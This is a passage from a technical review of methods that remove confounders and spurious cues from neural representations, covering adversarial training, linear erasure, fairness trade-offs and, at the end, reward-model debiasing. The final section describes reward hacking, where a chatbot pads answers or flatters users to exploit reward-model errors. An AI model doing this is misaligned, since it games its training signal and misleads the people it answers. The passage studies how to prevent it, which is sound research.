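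| Patient | h = t | h = t + 0.1s |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with the disease | 3 | 3.4 |
| Healthy woman | −5 | −3.5 |
| Man with the disease | 5 | 3.5 |
| Healthy man | −3 | −3.4 |

An adversary that guesses sex from the sign of h is right 50% of the time on both versions if the four groups are the same size, and 80% of the time in the 80/20 population. Moving its threshold wouldn't separate the versions either, since both rank the patients in the same order. The head classifies everyone correctly with either version, but its margin is 3 with the clean version and about 3.4 with the other. Training that rewards a large margin therefore favors the version that uses sex. But a new patient, a man with mild disease (t = 1, s = −15), gets 1 from the clean version and −0.5 from the other, which misses his disease.

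This argument concerns the adversary's accuracy, but training uses the adversary's loss, which also depends on how confident its predictions are. Kumar and colleagues show that the combined objective can also favor the confounded version, under stronger assumptions. The target and confounder labels must agree on the head's hardest cases, and the confounder's features must help the head on those cases more than they help the adversary on its own hardest cases. The proof also uses the margin as the loss and keeps the lower encoder fixed. It shows only that adversarial training can fail in this way, so the experiments are needed to show whether it does.

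### The spuriousness score

To measure failure without knowing which features belong to the confounder, Kumar and colleagues look at the exceptions, the cases that go against the usual association. For a classifier f, the spuriousness score is

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f)/A*|

where A(f) is the classifier's accuracy on the exceptions and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same cases. To get a clean classifier, they train on cases that all have the same confounder value, such as women only.

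In the 80/20 population, the exceptions are the healthy women and the diseased men. The signs-only classifier classifies 70% of them correctly and scores 0. The sex-only classifier gets all of them wrong and scores 1, and a classifier that gets 35% right scores 0.5. The clean reference is imperfect because it learns from fewer cases and, if trained on women, may work badly for men. Because the score is an absolute value, a classifier that does better than the reference also gets a positive score.

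Swapping the target and confounder labels gives a spuriousness score for the confounder predictor, with a reference predictor trained within one target class. An audit needs this check when its confounder predictors may be relying on the target's features. Kumar and colleagues trained predictors of an unwanted attribute on representations that did not contain it. Accuracy was about 50% when the attribute and the target were unrelated, but both accuracy and the predictor's spuriousness score rose with the correlation between them. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the representations contained the attribute.

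### What happened to clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on one artificial dataset and three real ones: MultiNLI, where the task is to compare two sentences, and the two kinds of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used. They varied κ, the share of examples in which target and attribute agree. κ is 0.5 when the two are unrelated and 0.8 in the 80/20 population.

The null-space projection experiments started with classifiers that had never learned to use the attribute, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged.

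| Dataset | Target | Unwanted attribute | Clean classifier's accuracy after repeated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Contains a number word | Sentence length | 50% at every κ |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence contradicts the first | Negation words | 50%, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race | Below 60%, except at κ = 0.5 |

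Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. On the synthetic text with κ = 0.8, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy first dropped, more than before the first projection.

These results use a frozen head, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. Refitting the head after every projection reduced the damage, but for κ above 0.8 accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three reported datasets (synthetic text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE). Amnesic probing, the removal test from the last section, would therefore give the wrong result for these classifiers. Comparing with the removal of random directions wouldn't fix this, because removing a tilted predictor's direction damages the target far more than removing a random one.

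The evidence against adversarial training is more mixed. Kumar and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2 and kept the most effective one. On MultiNLI, the adversary lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero, and on the tweets it made no significant difference.

They also took clean classifiers and continued training them with an adversary on correlated data. The spuriousness score rose on both MultiNLI and the synthetic text. On MultiNLI, ordinary training on correlated data also gives a high score, so the data, rather than the adversary, may have caused the rise. The synthetic result is more convincing because, with 10% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, the score stayed at zero under ordinary training but not under adversarial training. Without label noise, it stayed at zero under both. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the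 effect. The adversary was always a single linear layer trained on all the examples, so the results don't cover CF-Net's restriction to one target class.

### Does the problem carry over to weight filtering?

Kumar and colleagues didn't test weight filtering, but they conjecture that any method based on such a predictor will fail in similar ways. What follows is an inference from their argument, not a result they reported.

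If the encoder stores t and s as two separate features, filtering is safer than projection. The tilted predictor gives the sex feature a larger weight than the disease feature (0.8 against 0.6), so a filter that deletes only the feature with the larger weight leaves the disease feature untouched.

But suppose the encoder stores the same information as u = t + s and v = t − s. A clean diagnostic head is then 0.5u + 0.5v, which equals t and diagnoses all four patients correctly. The maximum-margin sex predictor becomes 0.7u − 0.1v. The weight on u changes most, so the filter deletes it and leaves the head with 0.5v. This gives −0.5 for the diseased woman and 0.5 for the healthy man, so both diagnoses are wrong. If these four patients stood for the groups in the 80/20 population, accuracy would fall from 100% to 20%, and the head would be using sex in reverse.

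The danger therefore depends on how much the two tasks share features. Sheng and colleagues found that training on dementia and training on gender change many of the same weights, which suggests that sharing is common. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the removal method on a classifier that doesn't use the confounder, to see whether the classifier stays accurate and still doesn't use it. This simple check also works for filters.

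### Better training data for the predictor

One remedy is to balance the confounder predictor's training data. This clearly helps, since the clean classifiers for MultiNLI and the tweets survived at κ = 0.5. But it isn't guaranteed to work, because a maximum-margin predictor depends only on the hardest cases, and repeating or reweighting patients doesn't change those cases. With four groups of equal size, the best direction in the example is still 0.6t + 0.8s. Balancing helps methods based on averages more. If every patient in the 80/20 population resembled one of the four in the example, the direction between the average woman and the average man would be (0.22, 0.98), with the disease feature first. Balancing the groups changes it to (−0.10, 0.99), which is much closer to the sex feature.

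Training the predictor within one target class goes further, and CF-Net trains its adversary this way. For the two diseased patients in the example, the maximum-margin direction is again (−0.10, 0.99), this time without balancing. Projecting it out leaves t at 3.4 for both diseased patients and −3.4 for both healthy ones. The small tilt that remains comes from the diseased man's stronger signs (5 against 3). If that difference is an accident of the sample, sex will still slightly influence predictions for new patients.

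Kumar and colleagues point to a method that needs no predictor. The user writes pairs of inputs that differ only in the unwanted attribute and trains the network to give both the same representation. This is practical for negation words, but much less so for an author's gender or a patient's age.

### Erasure that protects the target

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) keeps the finished representation but restricts what erasure can remove. The method fits a target direction and a confounder direction together and requires them to be perpendicular, so the confounder direction is less likely to pick up target features. It repeats this to find more directions, uses statistical tests to decide when to stop, and removes only the confounder directions. It beat earlier erasure methods on two image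 datasets and MultiNLI. However, if the network's own target and confounder directions aren't perpendicular, the fitted directions can't match both exactly.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) extend *LEACE* (2023), which makes the groups' averages equal with the smallest possible change. Their method, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), also keeps the covariance between the representation and the target exactly the same. They tested it on Llama language models by having them continue sentences about people in various professions with "he" or "she". The aim was to remove stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, and keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he".

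| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fact | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but in Llama 2 it made that effect considerably stronger than it was before, so preserving the covariance doesn't preserve the model's behavior. SPLICE also has no advantage over LEACE if the user refits a linear head without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that the two methods then give identical predictions, because both remove the same direction and the features they leave differ only by a reversible transformation.

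He and colleagues trace the problem to requiring the representation to have the same average for every value of the attribute. When the target and the attribute are correlated, a representation with a usable linear target signal can't meet this requirement both overall and within each target class. Their method, TC-LEACE, drops the overall requirement and equalizes the averages only within each class. Fitting it takes cases labeled with both the target and the attribute, but it then applies the same adjustment to every case, so it can be used on new patients without a diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs for the X-rays of collapsed lungs and chest tubes.

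| | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoids three quarters of the linear classifier's loss for about the same leakage. Some of that could have come from keeping the tube as a shortcut, but the classifier also did better than with LEACE on patients without a tube (0.854 against 0.808). On 85 pairs of mostly weakly correlated face attributes, the advantage was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE doesn't stop nonlinear attackers either. It also estimated one of its two directions from only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

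Protecting the target is harder when the erasure is nonlinear. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled tests, existing methods either left much of the unwanted information or destroyed everything useful. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026), which reports the best results so far on nonlinear erasure, uses a classifier to guide the removal but confines each change to the directions in which natural representations vary. This constraint should limit the damage to other information, but it doesn't stop the classifier from relying on target features, since those vary naturally too.

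## What removal costs in accuracy and which bias survives it

Even a removal method that leaves the target's own features intact can reduce accuracy, because completely hiding a confounder that is correlated with the target also hides some information about the target. Removal can also leave a bias that no adversary trained to predict the confounder would detect, because predictions can be uncorrelated with the confounder and still misrepresent what the input contributes to the target.

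### The base-rate limit

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if predictions are marginally independent of a two-valued confounder, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are actually positive cases.

The proof is short. Marginal independence means that the classifier labels the same share r of women and men as diseased. If the true share among women is π_w, the classifier must be wrong about at least |π_w − r| of them, since every missing or surplus label is an error. The same holds for men, so

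e_w + e_m ≥ |π_w − r| + |r − π_m| ≥ |π_w − π_m|

In the 80/20 population, the error rates for women and men add up to at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Half the patients are women, so the average error is at least 30%, even if the scan shows the disease perfectly.

An encoder can reach this limit by giving each of the 1,000 patients one of three codes.

| Code | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100, all diseased | 100, all diseased |
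| B | 300, all diseased | 300, all healthy |
| C | 100, all healthy | 100, all healthy |

Every code has as many women as men, so a person's code reveals nothing about their sex. The head can diagnose everyone with code A or C correctly, but it will misdiagnose about 300 of the 600 people with code B however it labels them. If it labels them all diseased, it misdiagnoses 60% of men and no women. If it labels them all healthy, it misdiagnoses only women.

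The encoder has to use each patient's sex to assign these codes, because it gives every diseased man code A but three quarters of the diseased women code B. A classifier that treats the sexes alike is less accurate. Suppose it flags a share t of diseased people and a share f of healthy people. It then flags 0.8t + 0.2f of the women and 0.2t + 0.8f of the men. These shares are equal only if t = f, in which case the classifier is right 50% of the time.

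Accuracy falls less when the confounder is only partly removed. Zhao and Gordon show that the lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates falls by the difference between the shares of women and men that the classifier flags. That difference can't exceed d, the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. If the groups are equally large, the best possible attacker identifies a person's group correctly in a share (1 + d)/2 of cases. If that attacker's accuracy is 55%, d is 0.1 and the average error in the 80/20 population is at least 25%.

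For a classifier that treats the groups alike, 0.6(t − f) can then be at most 0.1, which limits accuracy to about 58%. Obliviator's accuracy on the 80/20 tweets was close to this limit at the same level of leakage. If the test tweets also had an 80/20 mix, the conflict between the two goals could explain most of its drop in accuracy.

### How conditional independence avoids the limit

Requiring conditional independence doesn't force any errors, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the representations match within each target value, the lower bound on the summed error rates falls to zero.

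Their method trains two adversaries, one for each target value, and a head whose loss gives the positive and negative classes equal total weight. They tested it on Adult, a set of 1994 US census records, by predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000. At the highest λ, the difference between men's and women's error rates fell to almost zero, compared with about 0.12 for the other methods. But the error rates rose, because only a quarter of the people earn that much and the loss gives them half the total weight. On COMPAS, a more evenly split dataset about reoffending, the method lost less accuracy than the alternatives.

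Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared the two kinds of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They widened the difference in base rates by deleting half the positive cases from one group. The table shows four of the seven results. The error gap is the difference between groups in error rates among cases with the same target value.

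| Dataset | AUROC: ordinary | Marginal | Conditional | Error gap: ordinary | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the Dutch data, marginal removal created an error gap where the ordinary network had almost none. A useful classifier that flags equal shares of two groups with different base rates has to miss more positive cases in one group or raise more false alarms in the other. Conditional removal lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 on the tabular data. It shrank the error gap on every dataset except one, in which one group had fewer than 80 rows.

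Both kinds of removal reduced accuracy only slightly on the X-rays, but they were incomplete: attacker models could still predict the patient's group with an AUROC of about 0.6. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removing demographic information because their methods hadn't actually removed it.

Conditional independence also still holds when base rates change. A fixed encoder gives diseased women the same distribution of representations however many of them there are, and the same is true of the other three combinations of sex and disease. Marginal independence depends on how common each combination is. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data with equal base rates and tested them on data where the rates differed widely. With marginal removal, the difference in the shares of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while with conditional removal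 the error gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

Conditional independence has its own drawbacks. The signs-only classifier from the 80/20 example has the same error rates for both sexes, but its positive result means a 90% chance of disease for a woman and a 37% chance for a man. A doctor who knows only the result would overestimate the risk for men. Conditional independence can also hide real differences in severity. The encoder has to give diseased women and diseased men the same distribution of representations, even if the women tend to be more severely ill. The same representation would then indicate a different severity in a woman than in a man.

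### When removal seems to improve accuracy

The base-rate limit applies only to the population whose base rates were used to calculate it. If a network trained on the 80/20 population is used on one where women and men have equal rates, the limit there is zero. Dropping a shortcut can even raise accuracy where the association has weakened or reversed, as with the signs-only classifier. Two studies of the same network could therefore find a loss of accuracy on data like the training set and a gain elsewhere.

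A penalty for dependence on a confounder can also appear to raise accuracy because it partly makes up for unrepresentative training data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, trained classifiers on 1,000 Adult records, only 5% of them from women, and tested them on data that were half women. Adding a penalty for marginal dependence on sex raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%. Reweighting the training data toward the test population, without the penalty, gave 77.5%, which is 1.3 points higher than with the penalty alone.

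This comparison is worth copying, but the figures are weak evidence for the size of the effect. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in Adult are high earners, so labeling everyone a low earner would score about 79% on a balanced test set, better than all three classifiers. The same paper reports 82.3% for ordinary training with only 1% women. Also, only the group sizes shift here, so this isn't confounding shift.

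### The region of possible trade-offs

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every possible representation as a point, with its information about the target on one axis and its information about the confounder on the other. The set of these points is the feasible region. For categorical variables, the paper measures information in bits. An evenly split yes-or-no variable contains one bit, and a representation that determines the answer for everyone provides the whole bit.

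Their formulas give these points for the 80/20 population:

| Representation | Bits about disease | Bits about sex |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| The three codes A, B and C | 0.4 | 0 |
| The diagnosis alone | 1 | 0.28 |
| Diagnosis and sex | 1 | 1 |

A representation that hides sex completely can provide at most 0.4 bits of information about the disease, and one that reveals the full one-bit diagnosis must also provide at least 0.28 bits about sex.

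The region is convex, so any point on a straight line between two reachable points is also reachable. An encoder can reach such a point by using one representation for a random share of patients and another for the rest. Using the three codes for half the patients and the diagnosis for the other half gives 0.7 bits about disease and 0.14 about sex. A network with 0.7 bits about disease and 0.3 about sex therefore leaks more about sex than it needs to. For categories, the best possible curve may lie beyond this line, so a network on the line may not be optimal.

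For continuous variables, they found the exact boundary. Let ρ be the correlation between target and confounder, and α the share of the confounder's variance that the representation can still predict. For α up to ρ², the largest share of the target's variance that it can predict is, after rearranging their formula,

(|ρ|√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

A representation can reach this boundary if the features follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives:

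| Confounder variance still predictable | Target variance predictable, at most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 36% | 100% |

Reducing leakage from 1% to zero lowers accuracy by nine points, about as much as reducing it from 5% to 1%. A user who can tolerate slight leakage should therefore not require its complete removal.

#### Reading a curve traced by λ

Researchers usually explore the trade-off by training the same network with several values of λ. Zhao and Gordon did this on the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute to remove.

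| λ | Overall error | Men's error rate plus women's | Difference in share of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising λ to 5 removed 83% of the difference and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and removed almost nothing more, so 5 is the best of these settings for most purposes. The summed error rates are useful alongside the overall error because two thirds of the people are men, so the overall error could stay low even if a method became much less accurate for women.

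Values of λ can't be compared across setups, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the two losses. A fair comparison of two methods holds leakage equal and uses the same attackers for both. A curve of accuracy against leakage also shows only what one training procedure achieved.

In the information-plane study, an adversary trained on the Adult census dataset reduced the information about sex from 0.092 to 0.068 bits and the information about income from 0.216 to 0.202 bits. The researchers calculated that it was possible to keep 0.628 bits about income with none about sex, and concluded that the adversary was far from optimal. However, their calculation assumes that the input determines the target exactly. Census answers don't fully determine income, so much of the gap to the calculated boundary may be due to noise that no method could overcome.

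### Uncorrelated predictions can still be biased

Everything so far treats removal as a question of what the predictions reveal. Pfeuffer and colleagues ask whether the network correctly estimates what the input contributes to the target. They assume an additive model, in which the average target for a given input x and confounder c is

E[y | x, c] = β₀ + f_x(x) + f_c(c)

Here β₀ is a constant, f_x is the direct effect of the input and f_c is the direct effect of the confounder. Both effects average zero. "Effect" means a contribution to the prediction and needn't be causal, since in diagnosis the disease usually affects the scan.

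An ordinary network never receives c. With unlimited data it learns the average of y for each x, which is

f̂(x) = f_x(x) + E[f_c(c) | x]

The last term is the omitted-variable bias, the part of the confounder's own effect that the network can predict from the input and therefore attributes to the input.

The confounder can also act through the input. Pfeuffer and colleagues define the mediated effect as E[f_x(x) | c], the part of the input's effect f_x(x) that the confounder predicts. Subtracting it from f_x(x) leaves the residual effect.

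A small example separates these quantities. Let c and u be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x = c + u and y = x + 2c

The input x has a direct effect on y with a true slope of 1. The mediated part is c, and the residual effect is u. Regressing y on x alone gives a slope of 2, because the best guess of c from x is x/2, and twice that adds another x.

Now consider two ways to remove the confounder from this biased prediction, 2x:

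- **Subtracting it afterwards.** The average of 2x for a given c is 2c, and subtracting it leaves 2u. This is completely independent of c, so every attacker would fail, but it is twice the true residual effect. The slope of 2 came from the confounded data, and the subtraction doesn't correct it. Refitting the slope on u afterwards would give the right value of 1 in this linear example.
- **Requiring it during training.** Suppose the network may use only functions of x that average zero at every value of c. Since x is c plus normal noise, the average at each c is a smoothed version of the function, and only the zero function has a smoothed version that is zero everywhere. The network has to give everyone the same prediction, although x has a real effect.

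A scan contains more than one number, so a real network could keep features that are unrelated to the confounder, but it would still lose the mediated part of the effect. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that whenever part of the effect is mediated, the constrained network recovers neither the direct effect nor the residual one. The proof applies to predictions whose average is the same at every value of the confounder across the whole population. It doesn't cover an adversary trained within one target class.

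### Adding the confounder to the last layer

Their alternative is to give the confounder to the model, as statisticians do with control variables, so that the model doesn't have to credit its effect to the input:

1. Train the encoder to predict the target on one half of the data, in the usual way.
2. On the other half, keep the encoder fixed and refit the last layer with the confounder as an extra input. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, applies to the encoder's features.
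3. Swap the halves, repeat both steps, and average the two models. This is called cross-fitting.
4. For a new patient, calculate the prediction at each confounder value in the training data and average the results.

In the small example, step 2 amounts to subtracting what c predicts from both x and y. This leaves u in both, so the slope is 1, the correct value. Because of step 4, the hospital doesn't need the new patient's confounder value, which Metadata Normalization requires.

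The last layer has to be fit on data separate from the encoder's training data, because a large encoder can fit the confounder's effect on its training cases almost perfectly. On those cases, the last layer could divide the effect between the features and the control variable in any proportion without changing its predictions, so the data wouldn't determine how much belongs to each.

Suppose the signs of disease are 70% reliable for both sexes. Their effect and the effect of sex then add exactly on the log-odds scale, which a logistic head uses. In the 80/20 population, a woman with the signs has a 90% probability of disease and a man with them 37%, which average 64%. Without the signs, the probabilities are 63% and 10%, which average 36%. With a threshold of 50%, the averaged model therefore labels people by their signs alone and is right 70% of the time in all three populations.

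#### The UK Biobank experiment

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the method by predicting high alcohol consumption from brain scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. To control the confounding, they resampled the participants so that consumption depended strongly on sex, which served as the real signal, and in one version also on age, the confounder. Each training set had 5,000 resampled scans. In the test set of 2,500, age was unrelated to consumption.

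An ordinary network had an AUROC of about 0.70 when age was balanced in training and about 0.62 when it wasn't. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only when the encoder and the last layer were trained on different people. Splitting the data once reduced performance because each step had fewer scans, and cross-fitting made up for this. Splitting the data into three parts instead of two made the results more consistent.

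The experiment shows that refitting one layer can undo much of the damage from a known confounder, even though the encoder learned from confounded data. It is less informative about alcohol and the brain. The signal was mostly the participant's sex, so most of the predictive power disappeared when the researchers controlled for sex as well. They didn't test adversarial training or rebalancing on these scans, so the experiment doesn't show which method works best.

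#### What the method assumes

The effects have to be additive. If the same change in the brain meant more for older people than younger ones, the model would not capture the difference. In simulations, using a linear control for a confounder's curved effect left some bias.

The confounder has to be recorded accurately. If the user in the small example has only c plus noise with the same variance as c, the estimated slope is 1.67, so the control removes only a third of the bias. More data doesn't remove the rest, because measurement error causes it. In the researchers' simulations, the bias also grew with the noise until it matched that of a network without the control.

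The input must also vary enough among people with the same confounder value. In simulations, separating the effects of an image feature and the confounder took more data as their correlation increased, and the effects were never separated when the correlation was perfect. Refitting also can't restore useful features that the encoder failed to learn.

### Prediction and effect estimation

Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that any deep learning prediction model should control explicitly for known confounders. Their argument is strong when the aim is to estimate an effect, but weaker when the aim is only to predict. For the small example, the table gives the average squared error of three predictions in the training population and in two other populations where the confounder's direct effect is absent or reversed.

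| Prediction | Training: y = x + 2c | No direct effect: y = x | Reversed: y = x − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, ordinary regression | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| x, the true direct effect | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, the constrained network | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The biased slope predicts best in the training population because guessing the confounder from the input helps there. The true direct effect gives perfect predictions when the confounder has no effect of its own, and it has the smallest worst-case error of the three. But in the reversed population the constant prediction does better, because the confounder's direct effect there outweighs the part that acts through x.

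A hospital that wants reliable diagnoses can therefore judge a removal method by its accuracy and error rates in the populations the hospital expects to serve. Omitted-variable bias matters to it only if the bias worsens those results. A researcher who wants to know how much brain structure contributes to alcohol misuse needs an unbiased estimate, and neither high accuracy nor an adversary's failure to predict the confounder is evidence that an estimate is unbiased. Control variables can be used to estimate either the direct effect or the residual one, because the researcher can subtract the mediated part after fitting the corrected model.

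## Removing length and sycophancy cues from reward models

Chatbot developers run into unwanted cues when they train a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. A language model acts as the encoder, and a linear head turns its representation into a score r. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training minimizes

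−ln(1/(1 + e^(−(r(w) − r(l)))))

so a one-point lead means a 73% probability that people prefer the answer. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot write answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behavior.

People often prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, so length helps predict their choices. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several other cues that a program can count, such as paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. Another cue is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user. These cues cause the same problem as confounders, because we can't tell from the preference data whether people liked the detail or just the length. They aren't confounders in the strict causal sense, because they are properties of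 the answer itself.

The damage is greater than in an ordinary classifier because the chatbot learns to exploit the cue. In theory, the best chatbot for a given reward model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If padding an answer raises its score by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the padded version's probability relative to the short one grows by a factor of about 148. Exploiting a reward model's errors is called reward hacking.

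### DIR: hiding which answer was longer

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, proposed a method called DIR. It adds a second head that predicts a label b, which is 1 if the preferred answer was the longer one and 0 otherwise. The goal is to maximize

I(preference; answers) − λ I(preference; b)

where I is mutual information and "preference" is the reward model's prediction. Neither term can be calculated directly. Minimizing the usual preference loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, DIR uses the hidden states H from which the model calculates its scores. The scores can't contain more information about b than H does, so DIR lowers an upper bound on the information in H:

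CLUB = average of ln q(b | H) on real cases − average of ln q(b | H) on shuffled cases

Here q is the probability that the second head gives to b, and shuffling combines each H with the label of a random case. For each batch, training alternates between two updates:

1. Train the second head for one or more steps to predict b from the difference between the two answers' hidden states, h(w) − h(l).
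2. Update the reward model to lower the preference loss plus λ times CLUB.

(The paper's formula for the second loss has a minus sign that would make training raise the bound. The text makes the intention clear, but anyone reimplementing DIR should check the sign.)

Ordering pairs by preference lets a reward model satisfy DIR's condition and still favor longer answers when they are better, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the better answer always leads by one point on quality, and the reward model adds half a point to the longer answer. The better answer then leads by 1.5 points when it is longer and by 0.5 when it is shorter, so b can be inferred from the lead. Without the bonus, the lead is always one point and gives no information about b.

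#### When the bound holds

Li and colleagues state that CLUB is an upper bound for any q. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), who introduced the bound in *CLUB*, prove this only under certain conditions. The bound holds if q gives the true probabilities. If q is learned, it must be at least as close to the distribution of real cases as to that of shuffled ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If q fails this condition but is within a small error ε of the truth, the estimate is off by less than ε.

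The condition matters because an untrained head can make CLUB too low. If the head gives every case a 50% probability, CLUB is zero however much information H contains about b. If b is evenly split and the head always gives the correct label a probability of 2%, CLUB is about −1.9, even though H determines b completely and the true mutual information is 0.69. Gradient reversal has the same weakness, so with either method the head has to stay accurate as the encoder changes.

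#### Results for length

Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and reward was 0.533 for the standard model and 0.468 with DIR. The DIR correlation was the lowest of the methods they compared, but length still accounted for 22% of the variance in reward, down from 28%.

A stronger penalty had a much larger effect. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse answer has the more appealing length or formatting, while in the easy pairs the better answer does.

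| RM-Bench accuracy | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairs | 47.9% | 64.4% |
| Normal pairs | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Easy pairs | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Average of the three | 70.1% | 70.2% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty makes the model rely more on content. The table fits a simpler explanation, that the model relies less on style, which raises accuracy on hard pairs and lowers it on easy ones. Accuracy on another benchmark fell substantially at λ = 10, so they used λ = 1 for their main experiments.

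The researchers then trained chatbots with these reward models. The DIR chatbot averaged 66.2% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, on which the baseline scored unusually low. On a set of difficult prompts, the DIR chatbot's answers were 10% shorter (679 tokens, down from 754), and a language-model judge chose them over the baseline's 54% of the time.

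#### Results for sycophancy and format

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some training answers, usually the preferred ones. They tested the reward models on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. In one setup, they altered 80% of the training data and put the phrase on the preferred answer 70% of the time. Adding the phrase at test time then lowered the standard model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, but DIR's only from 87.2% to 86.2%. With 40% altered, the standard model lost only 1.8 points, so most of DIR's advantage there can't come from ignoring the phrase. A fixed opening phrase is also much easier to detect than an answer that endorses a user's mistake.

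To test format bias, the DIR paper added a small number of training pairs that favored bold text or lists for no good reason. The standard model then scored the bold version of an otherwise identical answer higher 89.0% of the time, and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. Removing the added pairs worked about as well, at 49.0% and 52.5%, but the model trained without them did worse than DIR on general tests.

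DIR can use several heads at once, but doing so reduces the benefit for each cue. With 40% of the data altered, accuracy on the sycophancy test was 82.6% for the standard model, 88.6% when DIR targeted only sycophancy, and 84.4% when it also targeted length.

### CausalRM: an adversary on the irrelevant features

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a paper for the ICML conference, place the adversary on the opposite side. Their method, CausalRM, needs no labels for length or sycophancy. It divides the representation h into 128 features that should determine the reward, z_c, and 512 that should be irrelevant to it, z_n. The reward head reads only z_c. The adversary tries to predict people's preferences from z_n, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make it fail. The encoder minimizes

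L_pref + 0.001 KL_c + 0.001 KL_n + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv

L_pref is the preference loss and L_adv is the adversary's loss. L_rec measures how badly a decoder reconstructs h from both sets of features. The KL terms penalize the information that each set contains about the answer.

The adversary removes information about preferences from z_n, but it doesn't remove length from z_c and may even move length into z_c. If length predicts preferences, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of z_n. The reconstruction loss then favors storing it in z_c.

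Only the other parts of the method can keep length out of z_c. KL_c penalizes storing it there, and the reconstruction loss encourages z_n to hold whatever z_c leaves out. But both apply to all information alike, and the penalty on z_c is weak. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of training pairs. With no other information, knowing which answer is longer lowers the preference loss from 0.69 to 0.61. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty would outweigh that reduction only if storing length added more than about 80 to KL_c. A rough record of length should add only a few units. The penalty should therefore remove length only if other features make it nearly redundant.

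#### Accuracy and tests on cues

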